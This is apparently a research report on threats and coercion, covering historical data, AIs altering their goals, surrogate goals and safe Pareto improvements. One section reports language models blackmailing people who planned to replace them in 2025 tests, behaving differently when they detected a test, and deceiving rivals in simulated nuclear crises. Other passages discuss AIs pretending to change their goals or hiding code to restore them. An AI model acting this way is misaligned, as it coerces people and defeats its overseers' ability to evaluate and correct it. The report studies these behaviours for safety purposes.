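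An AI might also make itself vengeful on purpose. An AI normally has reason to keep its goals, but Miller and colleagues argue that this can change when other powerful agents are around. An AI that wants only paperclips may expect to get more of them by changing what it wants, if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. Pretending to have changed would work even better, but only if the others didn't detect it.

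For example, the AI could give itself a goal that makes backing down from a threat feel like a loss of 3. This works like the forfeit discussed earlier, except that the target has no third party to bribe. Miller and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AI could add a desire for revenge, "even if it is costly", to deter attackers. A target could similarly make itself intensely dislike giving in to blackmail.

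These changes are commitments, so they carry the same risk that two agents' commitments will be incompatible. In Miller and colleagues' example, two agents who each can't bear to receive less than $80 out of $100 end up with nothing. An AI that dislikes giving in to blackmail also has to recognize it, as anyone who refuses blackmail must. Refusing to settle for less than $80 looks a bit like blackmail, but asking for $50 doesn't, and neither does a café withholding a coffee until you pay.

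Others may not trust that an AI has changed its goals, because it could hide a program that later restores the old ones. Rivals would look for such a program, and so would the AI itself, because with its new goals it wouldn't want to change back. This checking makes the change less useful. An AI already far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals.

A series of voluntary changes to an AI's goals can also end very badly by the standards of its original goal. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and agree to care equally about both products. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their current goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips, and the paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. An AI built to prevent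 suffering could lose its purpose in the same way. Miller and colleagues suggest accepting only changes that are also improvements by one's original goals, though allies would have less reason to trust an AI that did this.

Goal changes could also make threats rarer, since AIs might adopt some of each other's concerns to win trust. If the builders came to care about suffering even a hundredth as much as their neighbours do, carrying out a threat that loses the neighbours 1,000 would lose the builders 12 instead of 2. They would then need a 71 percent chance of success, instead of 29 percent, for the threat to be worth making. A little concern for the victims has as large an effect as a little spite, because the victims lose so much more than the builders do.

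### Finding out which actors matter most

Which actors cause the most harm depends partly on how targets behave. Suppose there are 99 indifferent threateners and one spiteful one, and each meets one target. If a fifth of targets always refuse and nobody can tell which, the indifferent threateners carry out about 20 threats and the spiteful one carries out no more than one. If everyone knows that all targets refuse, indifferent threateners that respond to incentives make no threats, and the spiteful one causes all the remaining harm. Better refusal policies would therefore make rare malicious actors responsible for a larger share of the harm.

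The spite term suggests a simple way to tell AI systems apart using points in a harmless game. Researchers could raise the number of points an opponent would lose if the AI carried out a threat, while keeping the AI's own loss fixed. An indifferent AI wouldn't change its behaviour, a spiteful one would become more willing to carry out the threat, and one that cared about its opponent would become less willing. As Macé and colleagues point out, we want AI systems to punish bad behaviour sometimes, so the test also has to distinguish spite from useful deterrence. An AI has no deterrent reason to punish an opponent it will never meet again when nobody else is watching.

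Evidence on whether the motives an AI picks up early in training survive to shape its final goals would also change how much Macé and colleagues worry about spite. So would evidence on how often developers will train AI systems in ways that reward harming rivals.

To study human leaders, researchers could ask people who know the candidates to rate their personalities before they take office, so that the damage leaders later do doesn't influence the ratings. They could then compare how often those leaders make and carry out threats under similar institutions. Surveys about punishment would be more informative if respondents had to give up some of their own payment to make a stranger lose money. The most important thing to measure would be how many respondents still paid as the stranger's loss grew.

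## What past coercion and experiments show

The arguments so far have used invented figures for how often targets refuse and how often threateners then carry out their threats. Researchers have counted some of the real threats made by states, kidnappers and other criminals, and experiments with people and AI models offer some evidence about motives. The counts are much better evidence about how often targets refuse than about what threateners do after a refusal.

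### Military threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which a state demanded that another state change something and threatened to use force if it did not. The list leaves out threats made during wars, threats against rebel groups, and demands too vague for both sides to understand the same way. Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. Two studies that Sechser cites found that threats meant to deter an attack on an ally worked 50 to 59 percent of the time, which fits the common belief that compelling is harder than deterring.

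*Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, applies a stricter test to the same records, counting a threat as successful only if the target meets every demand and the threatener never uses force. Just over 30 percent of threats met that standard. In some of the other cases, the target gave in only after a little violence, as China did in 1969 when the Soviet Union wanted talks about disputed territory.

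These failure rates don't show that the threateners miscalculated. With Clifton's payoffs, a threatener gains on average if more than 29 percent of targets give in, and real threateners succeeded slightly more often than that, even on the strict test. But nobody knows how closely Clifton's payoffs match those of real states.

Sechser's article doesn't report how often force followed a refusal. Someone could work this out from the data, which include whether the threatener used force in each episode and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died. Outcomes varied in two well-known cases. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove it out. Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979, and the American threat of force had faded by the time Iran let them go in 1981.

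Even that count would include some attacks that weren't carried-out threats. Austrian leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum in July 1914, because they wanted an excuse for war. Other threateners don't intend to act and are only testing whether the target will give in without a fight. Sechser includes insincere threats because the target often can't tell at the time that they are insincere. Threats with explicit deadlines are also rare, despite Slantchev's advice, because leaders like to keep their options open. If a threatener never set a date, it can drop its threat without anyone being sure that it has.

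Targets seem to respond to evidence that a threatener is serious. Half of the threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. But more powerful threateners succeeded less often. Those that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36 percent of the time, versus 60 percent for those that spent less.

Nuclear weapons don't seem to have made threats more successful either. In *Standoffs*, nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20 percent of cases and other states in 32 percent. After adjusting for things like the balance of conventional forces and the importance of the issue, the chapter finds no statistically significant difference between them. It argues that few targets believe a state would launch a nuclear attack over a disputed territory or policy, because the attack would do the state itself so much diplomatic,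 economic and political damage. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) is less dismissive. It finds that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 percent of the time, and predicts that it works better when the threatener has a large advantage in the nuclear damage it can inflict.

The disagreement matters here because nuclear threats are the closest historical example of threats of vast harm. If *Standoffs* is right, making the threatened harm enormous does little to make a threat more effective when carrying it out would also be disastrous for the threatener. This fits the threat game, but it would offer no protection from a group like the monument builders, who would lose only some building material by carrying out their threat.

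### Why weaker states refuse

Strong states usually threaten weaker ones, which refuse to give in surprisingly often. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) suggests that the weaker states are protecting their reputations, because looking like an easy victim is riskier when a powerful threatener can easily return with more demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) tests a related prediction on more than 200 threats and finds that targets are more willing to give in when they don't expect further challenges.

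Targets have some reason to worry that backing down invites more threats. In records of military disputes from 1816 to 2001, countries that had backed down without fighting in the previous year were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as countries that hadn't backed down for ten years. Some of this difference may reflect weaknesses that made countries back down and also attracted challengers, but the link remains after adjusting for relative power and for how many disputes a country had been involved in.

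An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation. Tingley and Walter had people play a simple version of the chain-store game, with a defender in place of the chain. Players who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge that defender. More surprisingly, defenders facing four entrants were just as likely to fight early on to build a reputation as defenders facing eight. So people may punish early challengers even when too few challengers remain to make it worthwhile.

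Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) point out in *Coercion and Provocation* that threats often seem to strengthen a target's resolve, even though they should weaken it by raising the expected harm from resisting. Their explanation is that giving in under pressure damages the target's reputation and honour, but they also consider whether something else explains the historical cases. If threats do provoke resistance, a worse threat might create new refusers, so a threatener can't assume, as in an earlier example, that it will always persuade some of the existing ones.

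### The threats that are missing

All of these records leave out cases where no threat was needed. A weak state that knows what its neighbour will do may hand over what the neighbour wants before hearing any demand. Sechser warns that two widely used collections of disputes and crises may miss the most successful threats, which bring immediate compliance, as well as threats that targets ignore. Sechser's own list includes such cases if the demand was explicit, but more than 90 percent of its episodes appeared in the news at the time, so it probably misses some private threats.

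Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes, the weaker side gives way quietly. In the other 40, the stronger side makes an open threat, and the target refuses 24 times. If only open threats are recorded, the refusal rate in the records is 60 percent, although only 24 percent of the disputes ended in refusal. An estimate of how often coercion ends in harm would therefore be too high if it were based on these records.

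The omission affects judgements about refusal policies differently, by making refusal look less effective than it is. When a policy of refusing works perfectly, no one makes the threat, so there is nothing to record. Recorded threats come disproportionately from threateners that ignore such policies, so a historian who studied only those threats would wrongly conclude that refusing never prevents any.

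Fearon (2002) argues that when a challenged state responds with a deterrent threat, the threat should fail most often in the cases where it is relatively most credible. A challenger that starts a crisis with an opponent that already looks willing to fight is likely to be unusually determined. Simply comparing successful and failed threats could therefore make credibility look useless, even though it has already deterred less determined challengers.

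*Standoffs* checks whether nuclear-armed states similarly have a poor record because they pick harder fights, but they seem to pick easier ones. About half of their demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that targets usually care about most, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. A statistical model that also estimates which states make threats gives much the same results.

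### Economic sanctions

Sanctions provide a larger sample and better evidence of what happens after a refusal. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened sanctions, imposed them, or did both, to make another country change its policies. The United States was the main sender in almost half. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

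Of the 1,024 cases with known outcomes, 384 ended with the target giving in at least partly and another 192 ended in a negotiated settlement. Of these 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often senders carry out refused threats. If 262 of the 567 cases without sanctions ended in success, the other 305 had neither sanctions nor recorded success. Suppose that in all 305 the target refused and the sender dropped the threat, and that all 845 sanctions followed a refused threat. Then senders carried out 73 percent of refused threats. This figure may be too high, because some senders imposed sanctions without threatening them first. It may also be too low, because some of the 305 outcomes are unknown and a few targets may have quietly complied.

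Even half that follow-through rate would be far from negligible, and it would contradict the simplest version of the threat game, in which nobody carries out a failed threat. Sanctions differ from that game, though, because the sender can still win after imposing them. They keep hurting the target until it gives in or the sender lifts them, and more than half of the recorded successes came after sanctions were imposed. Tariffs and import bans can also please the sender's own industries. A threatener with nothing left to gain would probably follow through less often than these figures suggest.

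### Kidnapping

Researchers disagree about whether refusing to pay kidnappers prevents kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions, using a model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift over time. Depending on the group, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013.

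*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) finds little evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions deters kidnappings. A terrorism database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, about eight a year, with no clear pattern after the United States announced its policy in 1973. Americans were the most frequent foreign victims, followed by the British, whose government also refuses to pay. French and German citizens were kidnapped less often, even though their governments are thought to pay ransoms regularly. But the difference may be due to more Americans and Britons being in dangerous places.

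Both findings could be true, because Brandt and colleagues measure what happens when kidnappers get something, while Jenkins looks at whether a government's announced policy protects its citizens. A policy can fail to protect them because kidnappers haven't heard of it or don't believe it. In the 1980s, the American government broke its own rule by secretly selling arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Many kidnappers also don't care who pays. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and a gang can demand money from a family or an employer instead of the government.

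The same thing happened in Argentina in the 1970s. The government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas turned to corporations, which had no policy of refusing. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks later kidnappings depend most on what happens to the kidnappers. Where the police usually catch them and courts punish them severely, there are few kidnappings even if families routinely pay.

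Some kidnappers have reasons to kill that a simple bargaining model omits. Jenkins notes that terrorists may make demands they know a government will refuse, so that they can murder the hostages and blame the government. A group holding captives from several countries may kill some of them to pressure everyone else. This second motive was described earlier for a threatener with many targets, but here the killing also attracts recruits and publicity.

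Commercial kidnapping is much more orderly. In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*, the economist Anja Shortland argues that insurers have come to govern it privately. The main danger is overpaying, because unusually large profits for kidnappers lead to a surge in kidnappings. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, about 20 firms at the Lloyd's of London insurance market compete to sell kidnap insurance but follow common rules when they resolve a case. Lloyd's can expel a firm whose behaviour makes things worse for the others. This usually keeps ransoms low and stable and the number of kidnappings predictable.

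The insurers also solve a problem of trust. A kidnapper who takes one foreigner and never expects to deal with the family again has little reason to return the hostage after payment. In an article for SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, Shortland explains that such deals need a "shadow of the future", where each side expects its conduct to affect later deals. A few insurers who handle many cases and share information can create that expectation when individual families cannot.

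The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance* puts the chance that a hostage returns alive at about 97.5 percent when insurers and professional negotiators are involved. So kidnappers carry out a threat to kill in at most one such case in 40, and probably fewer, since hostages also die of illness or in rescue attempts. This is the best evidence that two hostile parties can settle almost every time. But these settlements required repeated dealings, professional negotiators and a steady flow of ransoms, so kidnappers kept making threats.

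### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, steal copies, or both, and then demand money to restore the files or keep the copies private. Coveware, a company that negotiates with these gangs, reported that 85 percent of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only 23 percent did in the third quarter of 2025. When the gang had stolen data without locking it, 19 percent paid. Better backups explain part of the fall, since victims who can restore their own files have less reason to pay.

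The gangs did not give up, and the threat game shows why. Suppose a gang demands 5 and 23 percent of victims pay. Ignoring the effort of breaking in, the gang gains on average if it loses less than 1.5 each time it carries out the threat. Publishing stolen files takes almost no effort. If the gang loses only 0.05 by doing so, threats remain profitable until fewer than one victim in 100 pays.

Ransomware suggests that widespread refusal may not prevent threats. More than three-quarters of victims refuse to pay, and many of them suffer the harm, but enough others pay to keep the gangs in business. The gangs are also often out of reach of the victims' police. Of all the cases here, they may be the closest to an indifferent threatener that loses little by following through and doesn't fear retaliation, although the harm they do is tiny compared with the large-scale suffering this report considers.

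### People who reject unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would therefore accept any positive share. Researchers have repeated the experiment many times since Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first version in 1982. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders reject offers below about 20 percent roughly half of the time.

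A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 is in effect carrying out an unprofitable threat. The unspoken threat was to leave both players with nothing unless the split was fair, and it has already failed by the time the responder acts. People do this even with strangers they will never meet again, and when they have no way to commit themselves in advance. Proposers seem to expect low offers to be rejected, which is one reason they offer so much. *Credible Threats* (2025) similarly finds that when players communicate threats while bargaining, the threats deter other players from exploiting a strategic advantage.

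However, responders reject low offers mostly because they feel cheated, and an extortionist usually has no reason to feel cheated. The target of extortion resembles the responder, because the target faces an unfair demand. The results are therefore stronger evidence that targets will refuse even when refusing harms them than that threateners will follow through. They could also apply to threateners if each side believes it is resisting injustice, as in the blockade example.

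People are less likely to reject an unfair offer when more money is at stake. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in northeast India, raising the stakes a thousandfold to 20,000 rupees, which was several months' income. They reported in 2011 that the rejection rate approached zero as the stakes rose. If future targets of threats behave the same way, they will mostly give in when the threatened harm is very large. But the experiment only involved dividing money. It didn't test people whose deepest moral commitments were at stake, or who expected the other player to make further demands.

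### AI models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) also tested five language models in simulations where AI agents governed eight imaginary nations. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and the agents tended to build up arms against one another. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in a setting more directly about threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models could announce one action and take another, and they did try to deceive each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict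 sped up instead of stopping. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly.

These results are the opposite of what the settlement argument predicts for capable agents. They also differ from Affonso's finding that language models make fairly compatible demands when they bargain. The difference may come from the setting. In Payne's games, the models were acting out a crisis, and they were trained on a great deal of strategy and fiction in which leaders in a crisis refuse to back down. Nothing real was at stake either. Human players in war games use nuclear weapons more readily than a president would, and it isn't clear how much of the models' behaviour is also due to the lack of real stakes.

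In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would make threats without being told to. In fictional company settings, a model learned that someone planned to replace it or that its goals conflicted with the company's. It also found damaging information about the person responsible. Many of the 16 models, which came from several developers, used blackmail at least some of the time. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

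Anthropic designed the tests to leave the models few other ways to protect their goals, so these rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The tests also measured only whether models made threats. To learn whether a model carries out failed threats, we would need to see what it does after the person has refused and the replacement has gone ahead, when it has nothing to gain by releasing the information.

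Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail in these tests. This suggests that training can remove the behaviour, but the newer model often detected that it was being tested. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where its output described the situation as real, and in less than 7 percent of those where its output described it as a test. A low rate in a test that the model detects may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

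### How far the evidence applies to future groups

Future groups will probably also struggle to tell how determined their opponents are. In every kind of coercion described here, a substantial share of targets refuse, including some that are much weaker than the threatener. States have used diplomats and intelligence services to try to predict each other for centuries, and they still often fail. Groups that could inspect each other's decision-making should do better, but the record gives little support to the idea that capable parties settle simply because both would gain.

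Groups that rarely meet should care less about their reputations, so they should punish less and stubbornly refuse demands less often. One reason to doubt this is that defenders in Tingley and Walter's experiment fought for their reputations even when few opponents were left. Future agents might do the same if they inherit the instinct from us, either by descent or through training on human text.

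Binding commitments are a bigger departure from the past. Most threateners in history could change their minds, and some did, which spared many targets that refused. Suppose targets now refuse 60 percent of threats and threateners carry out half of those, so that 30 threats in every 100 end in harm. If binding commitments reduced refusals to 40 percent but made it impossible to back down, 40 in every 100 would end in harm. Commitments would have to more than halve the refusal rate to reduce the harm, and because threats would then succeed more often, there would probably be more of them. Sechser's figures give only modest reason to expect such a reduction, since half of the targets held out even after a show of force.

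The effect of scale is hardest to judge. The villagers in India rejected fewer offers as the stakes rose, and no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 to punish a refusal, which suggests that people become more careful when more is at stake. But nuclear powers have been careful largely because an attack would be terrible for them too. Ransomware gangs, who lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat, show no such restraint. Future threateners may behave more like the gangs if they can cause enormous suffering at little loss to themselves.

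The nuclear record is also too short to be very reassuring. *Standoffs* counts 39 failed threats by nuclear-armed states, several of them in the same crises, and none led to a nuclear attack. Most of those states never threatened to use nuclear weapons. Even if all of them had, and the cases were independent, 39 failed threats without an attack would be compatible with states carrying out as many as 7 percent of such threats. In the earlier comparison with by-product suffering, a chance of 1 in 1,000 was enough to make carried-out threats the larger source.

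## Whether threats can be redirected to something harmless

If a sizable share of targets will always refuse, as past coercion suggests, some threats will fail whatever anyone does. A few researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failed threats harmless, mainly through surrogate goals.

### How a surrogate goal works

Baumann explains surrogate goals with a story about Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can therefore demand money by threatening to kill her. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she dreads it enough, and Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay to prevent it, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

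People can't easily change their goals like this, but they might be able to build an AI that has such a goal from the start. The monument builders' neighbours could let an AI bargain for them, one designed to treat platinum spheres as being as bad as the neighbours consider suffering. If the AI refused a demand for stars, the builders would carry out their threat by making spheres, which would cause no suffering.

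The table shows what this does to the payoffs in Clifton's game, with the target's payoff first.

| Outcome | As the target's AI counts it | In real terms |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| The AI refuses and the original harm follows | −10, −2 | −10, −2 |
| The AI refuses and the surrogate harm follows | −10, −2 | 0, −2 |

The threatener does equally well with the original threat or the harmless one, because the AI responds to both in the same way. If one target in five refuses, the threatener gains 3.6 on average with either threat, but redirecting the threat reduces the target's average loss from 6 to 4. If the original harm is 1,000 instead of 10, the average loss falls from 204 to 4.

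The remaining 4 is what targets hand over when they give in. A surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, as Baumann acknowledges, so a target might want other defences.

### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate goal should not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it. An AI that dreaded something common, such as rust, would waste its owners' resources fighting it. Platinum spheres of an exact size practically never occur by accident, so Alice can otherwise behave as before. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which Alice minds the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. She would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult when the two sides disagree about the baseline.

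Threateners also have to believe that the target really has the new goal. If Bob suspects a trick, he will threaten Alice's life instead, which leaves her no better or worse off than before, since she still cares about her life. Once Alice has adopted the goal, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use the sphere to threaten her. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

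Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that these two requirements conflict. We usually infer what others care about from what they do, so an agent that never spends anything on preventing spheres appears not to mind them. It could spend a little to show that it is serious, but that would be a waste. AI systems may avoid the problem if others can inspect their goals directly.

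The surrogate should also make threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener. If the threatener in Clifton's game lost only 1 by making the sphere, instead of 2, the share of targets that had to give in for a threat to be worthwhile would fall from 2/7 to 1/6, so more threats would be worth making. If it lost 4, it would keep using the original threat. Baumann also worries that if a target adopted a goal that put threateners at a disadvantage, they might punish it by attacking what it originally cared about.

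Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. For example, new mining technology could make platinum cheap. The ideal surrogate would be similar enough to the original goal that both would become easier or harder to threaten together.

DiGiovanni gives a more exact version that doesn't require the target to dread anything. The target only has to be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally believable original threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. A threatener that would lose 2 by carrying out the original threat could then get the same response with a surrogate threat that would lose it 1.99, so it would switch. If the threatener doubts the arrangement, the target can offer a larger reduction in loss to make up for the risk.

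### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to get language models to respond to a surrogate threat, burning money, in the same way as to the original threat. They know of no earlier experiments with surrogate goals. In one of the 101 scenarios they wrote with help from GPT-4, a dishonest company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its business directory. The company originally threatens to spend a certain amount on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money.

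They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training, on examples that paired surrogate threats with suitable responses, such as those the model had given to the original threats. In the third, the model used separate conversations to decide whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrite any such threat as the original kind, and finally respond to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that a model fine-tuned for the rewriting did that step.

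The three-step method uses separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation reveals that the threat is a surrogate and nobody will get hurt. The last conversation therefore contains only what looks like an ordinary threat.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and estimated how likely the model was to give in. They then averaged the squared difference between its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat and its probability of giving in to the original threat before any intervention. A perfect match would score zero, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

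Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus from late 2023 and early 2024, about two years old when the paper appeared. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, in April 2024. It also refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step method produced usable responses from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

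A surrogate goal should not change the rest of a model's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5 percent, or by more than 10 percent if the model answered without reasoning first. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 percent. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

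In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to the original ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models rarely see truly pointless threats in their training text, because someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves probably knows that the other person would hate it. Carrying out a pointless threat hurts nobody, so in a sense such a model already has the protection a surrogate goal offers, but anyone can get whatever they want from it by making such a threat. The researchers had to add instructions against giving in to pointless threats before they could run their tests. They also had to adjust the prompt because some models tended never to give in to any threat.

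The experiment shows that an AI system can treat two kinds of threat nearly alike. But no threatener took part, so we don't know whether one would have switched to the surrogate. Even small differences in how targets respond could matter. If 80 percent of targets give in to the original threat and only 77 percent to the surrogate, the threatener gains an average of 3.6 from the original and 3.39 from the surrogate, so it does better with the original. The target could make the surrogate more attractive by accepting one that loses the threatener 1 instead of 2 when carried out.

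The models also had only two possible responses, and every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. A real business could answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Why a threatener might keep to the original threat

Surrogate goals can fail because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose a threatener would lose between 1 and 3 by carrying out the original threat, with every amount equally likely, and only the threatener knows the exact amount. If it would lose 2 by carrying out the surrogate threat instead, half of all threateners will still prefer the original. The target can persuade that half to switch by choosing a surrogate that loses them only 1, but threats then become worth making when just over one target in six gives in. As Baumann explains, the target has to accept a weaker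 bargaining position to get a better chance of redirecting threats.

Bob could also threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, to frighten her as much as possible, even if she cared more about the sphere than about her life. Baumann suggests having Alice dread larger spheres more, so that Bob can strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one. This helps only as long as a bigger sphere is an easier way to frighten her than adding a threat to her life.

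Some threats put pressure on more than one party. Alice's relatives don't want her to die either, so a threat to her life affects the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere affects only her. Suffering is an extreme case because so many groups object to it. To redirect threats against all of them, they would need surrogate goals that overlap the way their real concerns do, and Baumann sees no obvious way to coordinate this.

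A surrogate works less well on a spiteful threatener, because the threatener gets no satisfaction from a surrogate that harms nobody. When the original harm is 1,000, a spite of only 0.002 is enough to make the threatener indifferent between the original threat and a surrogate that takes no effort. The exception would be a threatener that is spiteful toward the bargaining AI, since the AI really does want to avoid the sphere.

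According to Baumann, Yudkowsky objected that the target may also want to get rid of the surrogate. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has the same reason to protect herself from threats about it as she once had to protect her life. She might adopt another surrogate or stop caring about spheres. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals, but concedes that nobody knows quite how to build this into an agent. Forbidding all changes to her goals would be too strict if she later discovered a good reason for one. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would act as if it dreaded the sphere whenever that was the best policy.

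### Whether the target would become tougher

A surrogate goal is neutral only if the target AI gives in as often as it would have without one. But refusing a threat against the surrogate goal leads to no real damage, so the AI's owners have a reason to want it to refuse more often. In Clifton's game, the owners lose 5 when their AI gives in to a surrogate threat and nothing when it refuses.

Vojtech Kovarik, whose objection DiGiovanni cites, illustrates the problem using the example of merchants who send caravans along a route with bandits. Suppose the caravans commit to treating unarmed bandits exactly as they would treat armed ones. The bandits can then leave their weapons at home, and nobody gets hurt. But each merchant now does better with a caravan that always resists, and bandits who foresee this will stay armed. Even if no merchant plans it, caravans will become more likely to resist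 over time if merchants whose caravans resist earn more and others copy them.

Kovarik concludes that these schemes fully work only if both sides act outside the negotiation as if nobody had ever thought of the schemes. Oesterheld agrees that this matters. A plan to hand one's affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years might change how someone trains their AI systems in the meantime.

But Oesterheld thinks it is easy to find situations that meet the condition. An agent that immediately changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people could also send lawyers to negotiate, and commit to paying them as if the surrogate losses were real. Even if the lawyers knew that nobody minds these losses, they would still earn more by avoiding them. Each client might be tempted to hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, although it may be hard to tell which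 lawyers are aggressive.

The two mostly agree on the logic. The target has to commit to giving in as often as it would have if only the original threat existed. Kovarik doubts that people can make such a commitment, because a world without surrogate threats may be too different for them to know how they would have acted in it. He finds the commitment more realistic for a single dominant AI that acts for a whole civilization.

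### Improving a game without predicting it

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, the wider class that includes surrogate goals. They imagined players who send representatives to play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play. The players can jointly replace the game with another that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes. The representatives should play the new game the same way they would have played the original, so everyone ends up at least as well off however they play.

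*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which the second driver has an extra option to concede. The first driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

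The second driver would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving is better for that driver whatever the first one does. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, and the drivers can benefit from this if they can make binding commitments and pay each other.

They do so with a *token game*. Each driver privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to let the two words determine how they will act and how much they will pay each other. The commitments produce these payoffs.

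| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the first dares, the second swerves, and the first pays the second 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve. Each gets −2 on average.

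Every payoff *v* in the ordinary game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Halving all the payoffs and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which choice is better in any situation, so the drivers should write "dare" exactly as often as they would have dared. Neither driver can end up worse off, because no payoff in the ordinary game, leaving out the option to concede, is higher than 5.

The drivers can both accept the token game without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 and would turn the coin toss down. The token game also gives that driver 5. If both drivers would dare one time in six, which is the mixed equilibrium, the token game raises their average payoff from 2.67 to 3.83, and real crashes fall from one encounter in 36 to about one in 86.

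### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games. Token games without payments made such an improvement possible in 9.0 percent of them. The share rose to 10.6 percent when players could also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, and to 46.3 percent when they could pay each other. But in 33 percent of all games, the improvements available with payments could help only one player, so the other would have no reason to object but also no reason to put in any effort.

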